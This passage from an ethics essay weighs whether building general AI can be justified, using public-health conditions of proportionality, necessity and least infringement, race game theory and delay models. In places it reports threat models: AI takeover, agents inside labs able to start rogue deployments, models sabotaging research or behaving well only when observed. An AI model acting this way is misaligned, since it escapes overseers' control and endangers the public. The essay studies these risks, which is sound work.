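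One reader of the essay replied that successful general AI would differ from other gambles because it could create a stable world in which nobody has to gamble again. In the formula, this means a very low h₁. If AI did create such a world, the argument from repetition would fail. But the same reader thought that the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI was tiny for the foreseeable future, which leaves little risk for AI to reduce. The world would also have to be safe from later AI systems. If it took five generations of general AI to reach stability, and each carried the same risk, that risk would have to stay below about 1.8% to keep the total within the 8.6% threshold.

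Others would reject any limit because they think benefits cannot offset some wrongs. Most people agree that a surgeon may not kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five. On this view, exposing people to a serious risk of death without their agreement is wrong in the same way, however many lives it might save. Häggström comes close to this view when he calls it "morally impermissible" to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety.

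But the surgeon's victim is certain to die, while a careful driver only risks hitting a pedestrian and does nothing wrong. A strict rule against imposing deadly risks would forbid driving, so its defenders must still set a limit on how large a risk can be before the rule applies. Häggström himself accepts that some tiny risk of extinction would be tolerable. Childress and colleagues do not treat any moral consideration as absolute, so in their framework a sufficiently large and probable benefit could outweigh even this wrong.

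### The risk of refusing

Developers can reply that refusing to build general AI also gambles with other people's lives. A child born this year never agreed to live with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Bostrom says the choice is not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", since both paths are dangerous. If a government banned general AI and everyone then died in a pandemic it could have stopped with AI, the victims would not have consented to that risk either.

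This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks that lack of consent settles the matter. A ban would leave people in danger and also stop someone who was trying to help them. Similarly, a coastguard who held back a volunteer lifeboat would owe the people in the water a good reason.

But the two cases are not quite equal, because a company that builds general AI creates a new danger, whereas one that declines to build it has not created the pathogens or the missiles. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and the 2002 framework reflects this by putting the burden of proof on whoever infringes. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a government can lift a ban if the other dangers grow. This asymmetry favours caution, but caution can still do harm, since people who die during the ban are also lost for good.

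If everyone agreed to treat both options as equally lacking in consent, the choice would depend on which one the estimates suggest is safer. Developers should be allowed to proceed if general AI will probably save people, but not if it is as likely to kill them. On current evidence, general AI would replace a risk of perhaps 9% over the century with one that informed people put anywhere from 3% to 70%, and developers have not shown that it is likely to provide the protection they promise. That does not meet the proportionality condition, although a well-supported estimate of AI risk below 1% would considerably change this assessment.

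## Necessity: could the same goal be reached with less risk?

A tuberculosis patient who stops treatment too early can become infectious again and pass on a strain that the usual drugs no longer kill. A health officer could prevent this by detaining the patient until treatment is finished or by offering rewards for finishing it. Childress and colleagues use this example, and they give rewards priority, all else being equal, because rewards do not infringe the patient's liberty.

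New York City faced this problem in the early 1990s, during an outbreak of drug-resistant tuberculosis. Health workers watched most patients take their medicine, often giving them food or travel vouchers for turning up. Officials detained only a small minority who kept abandoning treatment. Detaining the other patients would probably have worked too, but it was not necessary.

General AI may be like detention in this respect. Even if it would protect people, milder measures might protect them as well.

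### What "necessary" means

Allen and Selgelid conclude that a measure is necessary if no equally effective alternative is morally preferable. They point out that the condition cannot require a measure to be the only one that will work, which is what "necessary" means in everyday speech. Most public health problems have several possible solutions, so a condition that strict would rule out many good policies. For example, rewards and detention can both get a patient through treatment, so a health officer would be allowed to use neither.

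A developer therefore does not have to prove that only general AI could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. But if even one alternative would work as well and endanger fewer people, general AI is not necessary.

### Who has to prove it

Childress and colleagues write that, to meet the burden of moral proof, those who want to detain patients must have "a good faith belief, for which they can give supportable reasons", that coercion is necessary. In many contexts, they don't have to try the alternatives first and show that those alternatives failed. For example, if a patient has already dropped out of reward schemes in two other cities, an officer can reasonably expect a third scheme to fail.

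For each danger that general AI is supposed to reduce, a developer who accepted this burden would have to identify the best existing measures, estimate how much risk would remain if governments used them properly, and explain why general AI would remove more of the risk. It would not have to wait for those measures, such as a treaty or a vaccine, to fail. The words "in many contexts" leave room for a stricter requirement in others. Childress and colleagues do not say which contexts they mean, but an irreversible risk to everyone seems a good candidate.

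Altman, Amodei and Hassabis do not make such a comparison in the statements quoted above. Hassabis comes closest when he expresses doubts about collective action on climate change. Those doubts are the right kind of reason, but climate change is one of the smaller existential risks.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, also puts the burden of proof on those who would build general AI, but relies on the precautionary principle. Under this principle, when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying precautions. Klotz thinks the principle allows general AI to be built, but requires its builders to show that the risks are manageable.

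Allen and Selgelid doubt that the burden of justification should fall on one side alone. Delaying an effective measure also harms people, so those who want to delay it arguably owe a justification too. Because the condition is a comparison between equally effective measures, critics who propose an alternative should have evidence that it would work equally well.

Their second point is a fair warning to critics of AI, who can easily say that vaccines and treaties would reach the same goal. But complete neutrality seems wrong, because a mistaken delay is much easier to correct than extinction. A reasonable compromise is for critics to show what the alternatives can achieve, and for developers to show what those alternatives would leave undone and why general AI would do it.

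### Trans fats and the cost of waiting

Philosophers have already argued about this problem in the case of trans fats. Food companies used these fats to make products last longer, but the fats raise the risk of heart disease. Votruba (2010) explains in *Trans Fats, the Rational Consumer, and the Role of Government* that in 2006 the United States began requiring labels to list trans fats, and New York City restricted them in restaurants.

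In *Trans Fat Bans and Human Freedom* (2010), David Resnik argued that governments should ban a type of food only when milder policies, such as education and labelling, are likely to be ineffective. He thought these policies might together work as well as a ban, in which case a ban would fail the necessity condition, but he acknowledged that the evidence was not yet available.

James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that many people would probably die while governments waited for that evidence. Votruba cites an American Medical Association estimate that replacing trans fats would save 30,000 to 100,000 American lives a year.

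Allen and Selgelid call such losses forgone benefits. They agree that these matter but say Wilson and Dawson were wrong to count them under necessity. The condition compares only measures that work equally well, and choosing the milder of two such measures causes no extra deaths. Deaths during a delay belong in a separate weighing of benefits and harms.

Later evidence mostly favoured bans. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality* (Allen, Pearson-Stuttard and colleagues, 2015) models policy options for England. It estimates that a total ban would prevent or postpone about 7,200 deaths from heart disease between 2015 and 2020, compared with 1,800 to 3,500 for better labelling or a ban limited to restaurants and takeaways. The total ban, the most restrictive option, would also do most to narrow the gap in heart deaths between rich and poor areas.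 The paper does not model education campaigns. *Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids* reports that the United States and Canada both started with labels and later effectively banned artificial trans fats.

Resnik's hope that milder policies would be enough therefore looks too optimistic, and critics of general AI could make the same mistake. Suppose again that general AI would cut the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year. Each year without it would then add about 0.09 percentage points of existential risk, or roughly 7 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, which anyone proposing a delay has to take seriously.

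But a ban on trans fats carried no risk of mass death, whereas a one-off AI risk of 5% amounts to 400 million expected deaths, about as many as 55 years of delay would cause at the rate above. Spending a few years on the alternatives would be a small loss by comparison if it gave humanity a good chance of avoiding the AI risk or greatly reducing it.

### What the alternatives can do

On Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics are the most important case. Monitoring can give early warning of an outbreak. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered a booster vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine, before any case of paralysis appeared there. Monitoring works best for pathogens officials already know to look for, so a new engineered virus would be harder to detect.

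Vaccines have an even better record. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the final campaign to eradicate it, which began in 1967, cost only about $300 million. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths from the disease in their first year. A pathogen built to spread quickly could still kill many people before a vaccine was ready. Cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of good masks would help in the meantime, because they work against almost any airborne disease.

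Pathogens can also be made harder to build. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but the checks have serious gaps. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that AI design tools could rewrite the genes for known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the team helped update the software, it caught about 97% of the rewritten genes most likely to produce working toxins. Governments could close many of the remaining gaps by making good screening compulsory, which would require no new scientific discovery.

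These measures are fairly cheap. A G20 panel estimated in 2021 that international funding for pandemic preparedness needed to rise by at least $15 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. Only some of that spending brings general AI closer, but the world could afford to do much more about pandemics.

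Arms control has also achieved a great deal, but it is fragile. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. Treaties caused much of this fall, helped by the end of the Cold War. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the remaining warheads could still cause an enormous catastrophe.

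For asteroids, the alternatives are already so good that general AI could add little. Astronomers have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of these is known to threaten the Earth in the next century. In 2022 a NASA mission costing about $325 million changed a small asteroid's orbit by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it.

Klotz says the most compelling objection to the paper's argument is that intelligence can prevent extinction, for example by deflecting asteroids. Part of the paper's reply is that no intelligent species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction, and that human intelligence has so far created existential risks faster than ways to control them. The NASA mission suggests that the first point is a little too pessimistic. But the mission does little to support developers' case, since people carried it out without general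 AI.

Specialised AI tools could provide some of the benefits that developers promise. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, which helps researchers design drugs and vaccines. It cannot make plans or copy itself to another computer. Society could also keep using today's more general models for defence, as Project Glasswing did, without building much more capable ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that several writers want to steer AI towards forms that favour defenders, but says more research is needed to establish whether this would work.

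All of these measures have moral drawbacks. Sewage monitoring can intrude on privacy, DNA screening slows honest biologists, and weapons inspections may expose military secrets. But none of these drawbacks is nearly as bad as a serious chance of human extinction.

A developer could object that governments have had most of these options for decades and have neglected them. If a city refuses to pay for rewards, its health officer cannot choose them, and detention may be the best option left. The objection has some force, but general AI would depend on the same governments to build the vaccine factories and sign the treaties, so their neglect weakens the case for general AI as well. A rich developer can also do more than a health officer, since it could pay for some of the neglected work itself and campaign for the rest.

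### If general AI would do more

A well-aligned general AI might still protect people better than all these measures combined. For example, it might design a vaccine against an unknown virus and plan its production within days. In that case the alternatives would be less effective, and the necessity condition would not settle the choice.

Allen and Selgelid illustrate the problem with an education campaign that brings 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, and a quarantine that brings 20 units at a cost of 10. Education has a much better ratio of benefit to cost, but quarantine brings twice the benefit, so the necessity condition does not favour either.

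Even if developers could satisfy the necessity condition by saying that general AI would outperform every alternative, they would still have to meet the proportionality condition, and the alternatives make that harder. Quarantine adds 10 units of benefit over education but also 9 units of burden, so it is only just worth choosing. A developer should likewise count only what general AI would add to the best alternative.

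The threshold formula given earlier can express this comparison. Suppose that better vaccines, screening and treaties would cut a hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.05%, and that general AI would cut it to 0.01%. The acceptable AI risk over a century then falls from 8.6% to 3.9%, because general AI would have less danger to remove.

Kass's framework is stricter than the 2002 condition when the options are not equally effective. As Allen and Selgelid quote it, planners must choose the option that poses fewer risks to liberty, privacy and justice, provided that the benefits "are not significantly reduced". Kass's rule would therefore probably require choosing a less risky alternative that achieved 95% as much as general AI, while the 2002 condition would not.

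### How the choice of goal affects the answer

A developer could also set a goal so broad that no alternative can reach it. If the goal is to end all existential risk, vaccines and treaties fall short because they can't prevent asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions. General AI may then be the only candidate, so it passes the necessity test almost automatically.

A health officer could justify detaining tuberculosis patients in the same way, by choosing a goal that only detention can meet. If the goal is to cure the patients, rewards for taking their medicine may be enough. Detention becomes necessary only if the officer instead aims to make certain that no patient ever misses a dose.

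Allen and Selgelid distinguish a policy's overarching goal from its subgoals. Quarantine and medicine both serve the overarching goal of protecting people in an epidemic, but quarantine stops the disease from spreading while medicine helps those who already have it. It would be absurd to allow only the one that infringes less, so they think planners should apply the necessity condition only to measures that share a subgoal.

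The goal of lowering existential risk includes subgoals such as detecting outbreaks early, keeping dangerous DNA out of the wrong hands, preventing a nuclear launch on a false alarm and deflecting asteroids. For each subgoal, a developer has to compare general AI with other measures that serve the same purpose. The case for general AI is very weak for asteroids. It might succeed for pandemics and nuclear war, but developers have not yet given supportable reasons to think that general AI would do better than well-funded alternatives.

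Splitting up the goal can also be unfair to developers, because a critic might list only the dangers that have a cheap remedy. Unforeseen dangers make up a large part of Ord's total, and nobody can design a specialised remedy for a danger nobody has thought of. A general problem-solver has an advantage here, which is probably the best argument that general AI is necessary.

Some measures simpler than general AI would help against many different disasters. Food reserves and isolated refuges with their own supplies would save lives after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or something unexpected. General AI might also create new dangers, as Klotz argues that general intelligence tends to do, though Klotz's evidence comes from a single species and is therefore only a reason for caution.

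To avoid choosing a goal that suits their answer, both sides could state how much risk they want to remove, and by when, before discussing how. For example, they might aim to halve the risk of an engineered pandemic by 2040. They could then compare general AI, vaccines and DNA screening, alone or in combination, against that same goal.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Many developers would say this comparison is irrelevant. If a rival company or country is going to build general AI anyway, a developer that switches to working on vaccines will not spare anyone the AI risk.

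This reply changes the goal from reducing other risks to reducing the risk from AI. Any protection against pandemics and nuclear war would then mostly come no matter who builds general AI, so the developer now offers to make the arrival of general AI less dangerous, either by being more careful than its rivals or by keeping AI away from a hostile government. Vaccines and asteroid surveys can't do that, so the relevant alternatives are now regulation, international agreements, shared safety research and better protection against theft.

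*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a version of the reply in which countries race for artificial general intelligence, usually because they expect the winner to be able to dominate the loser. The paper represents the choice as a game between two countries. The table gives each outcome's value to one country, first as supporters of racing see it and then with the paper's corrections.

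| Outcome | Value according to supporters of racing | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of values, a country does better by racing whether or not its rival races. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries then race even though both would prefer that neither did.

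Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to both countries racing because haste makes several disasters more likely. Misaligned AI might take over, or someone might use aligned AI to seize power. A rival afraid of losing might start a war, social institutions might break down under a series of shocks, or people might gradually hand over control to machines. Solving the technical alignment problem would remove only the first of these dangers. They also lower the value of one country racing alone, because a rival could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres, so winning might not bring dominance. They raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation could make AI safer and reduce the danger of war.

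With the corrected values, a country does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to refrain or to race. Refraining is then the better bet if there is more than a one in three chance that the rival will refrain too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rightly warn against relying on the exact numbers. If mutual restraint were worth 4 and racing alone 3.9, the outcomes would keep the same order, but a country would need to be more than about 91% sure that its rival would refrain.

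Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries can build such trust. Inspectors could monitor the large data centres that the most advanced AI currently requires, and sanctions could discourage cheating, though more efficient algorithms may eventually make cheating easier to hide. States could also deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that went too far, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether to recommend this, because the threat could itself lead to war.

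They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no country can be certain of this, partly because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that China was racing towards superintelligence. They also noted that the United States had loosened its controls on advanced chips, which a government determined to win such a race would be unlikely to do.

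The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the opposite in 2024, urging the United States to compete hard, partly for the sake of safety. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up some of its advantage to spend longer on alignment. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

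Aschenbrenner is right that a country with a two-year lead could pause for a year and stay ahead, while one with a two-week lead could not. But a lead makes people safer only if the country is willing to use it up by pausing. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China lets the United States win without starting a war and the American government puts safety first. They see little sign of that concern in the Trump administration, and add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States.

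The argument that others will build general AI anyway is more convincing from a company than from a government. A government can negotiate with its main rival, but a company that stops may lose its customers and staff to a competitor. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 general AI projects in 37 countries, and no developer can restrain them all by setting a good example.

But instead of racing, a company can support rules that bind its competitors as well as itself. Amodei considers a pause infeasible, and he may be right. Under the burden of moral proof, he would have to give supportable reasons for ruling out a binding agreement between governments as well as a voluntary pause by one company. Developers who campaign against such rules have a harder time claiming good faith, because they are helping to create the race they use as an excuse.

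## Least infringement: is general AI being built in the least harmful way?

A health officer who has good reason to detain a tuberculosis patient must still decide how. The patient could spend months in a prison cell, or stay in a hospital room with a telephone and visitors and go home once the infection cleared. Either would protect the public, but the hospital restricts the patient much less. Childress and colleagues' condition of least infringement applies to choices like this, and a developer faces similar ones about how to build general AI.

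### Does the condition add anything?

Childress and colleagues suggest that least infringement may follow from necessity, because a coercive measure should be "necessary in degree as well as kind". On this reading, if it is necessary to detain a patient, least infringement then determines how strictly and for how long.

Allen and Selgelid argue that necessity and least infringement are the same test in different words. If a measure is necessary, no equally effective alternative infringes less, so the measure is already the least infringing way to reach the goal. The reasoning also works in reverse. An officer who uses a prison cell when a hospital room would work as well fails both conditions.

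Allen and Selgelid also think that differences in kind can't be cleanly separated from differences in degree. A tax on sugary drinks seems milder than a ban, but a tax of 1,000,000% would raise the price of a drink to about $30,000, which amounts to a ban. In another example, a 20% tax on large sugary drinks applies only in the poorest areas and prevents as much obesity as a nationwide ban would. The tax is the milder kind of measure, but the ban may infringe less overall because it does not single out people who are already badly off. They conclude that officials should compare particular measures, counting all the burdens each one imposes.

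The same blurring happens with AI. If a developer restricted a general system to designing vaccines, it would be hard to say whether the result was a specialised tool or general AI built very cautiously. And a specialised system for designing viruses, sold to anyone who asked, could endanger more people than a strictly controlled general system.

In their reply to Resnik about trans fats, Wilson and Dawson objected instead that weighing liberty under proportionality, necessity and least infringement seems to count it several times. Allen and Selgelid answer that a measure has to pass every condition, so nobody is adding up a score. A gardener who checks that a plant has enough water, and also that it isn't drowning, is not giving water too much importance.

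If the two conditions are equivalent, a developer cannot justify general AI in the abstract but has to defend its own project, with the speed and safeguards it has chosen. Showing that some careful project would be acceptable does not justify a careless one. The distinction between kind and degree is still a convenient way to divide the questions. Vaccines, treaties and specialised tools are alternatives to general AI. If none of them is good enough and general AI is the right means, the remaining question is how to build it.

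### What a developer can change

A developer controls at least seven things that affect how much its project infringes:

- how fast it makes its models more capable;
- whether it works in stages, and what result would make it stop;
- what it lets new models do inside the company;
- who outside the company may use them, and with what safeguards;
- how much staff, money and computing power it gives to safety research;
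- whether outsiders can inspect its work;
- whether it shares what it learns about safety with competitors.

Safety research and the speed of development mostly affect the size of the AI risk. Outside inspection also gives the public a little more say in a decision that a few companies would otherwise make alone.

Some of these changes would delay the benefits of general AI, so a strict test that compares only equally effective measures might not cover them. Kass's framework suits them better because, as Allen and Selgelid quote it, planners must ask whether they can reduce a programme's burdens "while not greatly reducing the program's efficacy". If general AI would remove a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a year's delay would not greatly reduce its efficacy, since it would lose only about one hundredth of the protection general AI could provide over a century.

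### How long should a developer wait?

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises in his 2026 paper, gives a way to estimate how much delay is worthwhile. Let h be the yearly background hazard, r the AI risk if the developer launches now, and k the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the developer waits t years, humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, with an overall probability of

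exp(−ht) × (1 − r × exp(−kt)).

Waiting lowers the AI risk, r, at the rate k × r. But the background hazard, h, reduces the chance of a good outcome at the rate h × (1 − r), because a catastrophe during the wait changes the outcome only if the launch would have gone well. The best time to launch is when these two rates are equal, which happens when the AI risk has fallen to h / (h + k).

Suppose that the AI risk is 10% today and falls by 5% of its value each year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year, close to what Ord's estimates imply. Waiting then improves humanity's chance of survival until the AI risk falls to about 2%, which takes about 33 years. The first year of delay removes about half a percentage point of AI risk and adds only about a tenth of a point of background risk. Humanity's chance of survival is 90% if it launches general AI immediately, nearly 92% if it waits five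 years, and almost 95% if it waits 33 years.

If the background hazard were 1% a year, the developer should launch at once, because any AI risk below about 17% would be worth taking. The table shows how long it is best to wait at other rates of safety progress, starting from an AI risk of 10%.

| Yearly rate at which the AI risk falls | Best wait with a 0.1% hazard | Best wait with a 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|
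| 1% | 10 years, until the risk is 9% | None |
| 5% | 33 years, until the risk is 2% | None |
| 10% | 23 years, until the risk is 1% | 1 year, until the risk is 9% |
| 20% | 15 years, until the risk is 0.5% | 4 years, until the risk is 5% |

Nobody knows the rate of safety progress, and it may well change from year to year, but even slow progress can justify some delay. With a 10% AI risk and a 0.1% hazard, waiting is worthwhile if safety work reduces the AI risk by more than a relative 0.9% a year, or from 10% to about 9.9%.

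The calculation also favors developers because it assumes that a successful launch removes the whole background hazard. If general AI would only halve the hazard, delay would do half as much harm, and the best wait would be about 46 years, until the AI risk was down to 1%.

Suppose a company cares only about its own survival and has a 5% chance each year of going out of business before it can launch. By the same formula, it would accept any AI risk below 50%, and so would launch decades before it should. In Binder's model, a new safety technique that cut the AI risk from 60% to 40% could therefore lead such a company to launch at twenty times the best level of risk for humanity. This is a reason to combine sharing safety techniques with limits on when anyone may launch, but not a good reason to keep the techniques secret.

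### Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause

Bostrom recommends much shorter delays. In most of his cases the best wait is less than ten years, and when the AI risk is already low, he finds it best to launch as soon as possible. An early launch also makes more sense when safety progress is very fast, because the developer doesn't need to wait long, or very slow, because waiting gains little. The longest delays are best when progress is moderate, much as in the table above.

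His waits are shorter mainly because he counts ordinary deaths, which raises the loss from waiting to about 2.5% a year, from 0.1%. With safety progress of 5% a year and the 1,400-year life expectancy he assumes after superintelligence, any AI risk below about a third would justify an immediate launch, while a starting risk of 50% would justify waiting nearly nine years. Someone who wants general AI to prevent extinction should not adopt these figures.

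Another part of Bostrom's argument is useful whatever one counts as the benefit. He expects safety research to go unusually fast after general AI becomes available but before it is widely used, because researchers could then study the real system under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He imagines several weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, a pause of between a few months and a few years captures most of the gain. Sometimes it is worth speeding up the earlier work to reach this stage sooner. He calls the strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

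In September 2026 Amodei gave a similar reason for slowing down now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology with bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, developers can already make some of the rapid progress that Bostrom expects. That strengthens the case for pausing, since they no longer need to rush to get a system worth studying.

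Hurrying to build the system and then pausing also assumes that the system is safe during the pause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside such companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge. Such a deployment is far from a catastrophe, but if today's agents could start one, a company that built a much more capable system and then paused would be taking a serious risk during the pause.

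Bostrom also models a developer who does not know how dangerous its system is and has to rely on tests. The true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and the developer runs a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20%. A system with a 20% risk passes four tests out of five, and one with a 10% risk passes nine out of ten, so the tests detect terrible systems much better than moderately dangerous ones. The best plan is a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed date. Bostrom adds that the tests are worth little unless decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

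A pause can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that if it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may leap forward when it ends and give society no time to adjust. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These are good reasons to plan a pause carefully and to state in advance what would end it. Most of these risks apply less to a company that slows down and spends more on safety.

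### Restricted release

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which gave defenders a head start, is a good example of least infringement. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary users got most of the benefits, and Anthropic tried to withhold the most dangerous abilities.

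It is less clear that Anthropic restricted access for long enough. If Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated, the company could probably have given defenders several more months before other developers' models caught up. Whether two months was enough depends on how well the safeguards on Fable 5 worked and how many important flaws defenders had repaired by June.

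A restricted release also does nothing about the danger that METR described, because those agents were already working inside the companies. Controlling who can use a model makes a big difference if the main worry is criminals using chatbots, but limits on internal use are more important if the main worry is that developers will lose control of their own systems.

### The pace of development in 2026

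Developers have departed furthest from least infringement in how fast they build. In autumn 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

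The estimate is uncertain, partly because much of the evidence that METR saw but Anthropic redacted from the published report has several plausible interpretations. METR's main measure, a combined score on many benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by helping with the research.

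Faster progress leaves less time for safety work. Suppose general AI was ten years away at the old pace, the risk that it kills everyone starts at 10%, and safety research lowers that risk by 5% of its current value each year. The risk on arrival would have been about 6.1%. If general AI now arrives in five years and safety research has not sped up, the risk will be about 7.8%. In a population of eight billion, the difference is about 140 million expected deaths.

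AI will probably speed up safety research less than capability research unless developers deliberately move people and computing power into safety. A developer could reply that if AI doubled the speed of both, the risk when general AI arrives would not change. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and many safety problems are not well specified. Checking whether a program runs is much easier than checking whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed that someone is watching.

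"We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote in September, while METR's staff were still at Anthropic. At the end of November he announced some first steps. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", and moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

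The company gave something up to take these steps, and few competitors have done as much. But the steps are small compared with the acceleration. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at twice its old speed would make about 1.8 years of progress in a year. In the example with a 33-year wait, a six-week delay would lower the AI risk from 10% to about 9.94%. After subtracting the background risk, that would still be worth nearly four million lives in expectation, provided the delay postponed general AI and researchers used the time well.

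### How long is long enough?

Amodei proposes stricter rules than his company follows. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. If that wait is right for everyone, his company's 14-day wait is presumably not the least harmful way to proceed.

METR's study of Anthropic took 77 days, which falls within Amodei's proposed range. A company that waited only 14 days would be using its new model for research long before outsiders could finish a similar study. Outside reviews do find problems. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company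 that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That review appeared in November, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which should shorten the delay. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank's regulator can usually order it to make changes, while an evaluator who can only publish a report depends on the company to respond.

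In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring companies to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research, about twenty times as long as Anthropic's wait. They hope this would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own aims.

Another of their options divides up computing power. A company might have to spend at least 70% of it on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would make it share its safety findings and discourage it from hiding other work there. Auditors would then not have to decide what counts as safety research.

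Lifland and colleagues prefer, in principle, a direct limit on risk that independent assessors would enforce. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk a month. A company that stayed just below that limit for a year would impose a total risk of about 11%, more than Ord's estimate for all dangers other than AI over a century. A defensible limit would have to be far lower, and probably no one can yet measure such small risks reliably.

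Limits on capability are easier to measure but also easier to get around. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal is close to the stopping rule developers have lacked.

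Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted drawbacks. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A workable limit would therefore need several measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three that a company could publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well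 people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

### If one company slows down alone

Developers' main defence of their speed is that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone else. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly have this effect, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Slowing a project down does not make it less harmful if the delay lets a more reckless project finish first.

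But this argument only limits how long one company should wait. It does not justify refusing to wait at all. Suppose a careful developer is a year ahead of its rival, and the AI risk would be 5% if it launched first and 10% if the rival did. If it spends nine months of its lead on safety, it still launches first, and with a safer system. If it pauses for two years, the rival launches first and the risk doubles. The developer should therefore spend most of its lead on safety, keeping a margin in case the rival is closer than it looks.

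If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones may slow down too. Lifland and colleagues argue that the Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer advanced algorithms to steal. Conversely, Amodei admits that although Anthropic has more influence on safety when it leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Several of the less harmful choices hardly affect a company's lead. A company can publish safety techniques, restrict what its agents do unsupervised and admit outside inspectors while continuing to compete. These practices can also spread to other companies. Amodei says he asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is only his own experience, but his account is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely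 for staff.

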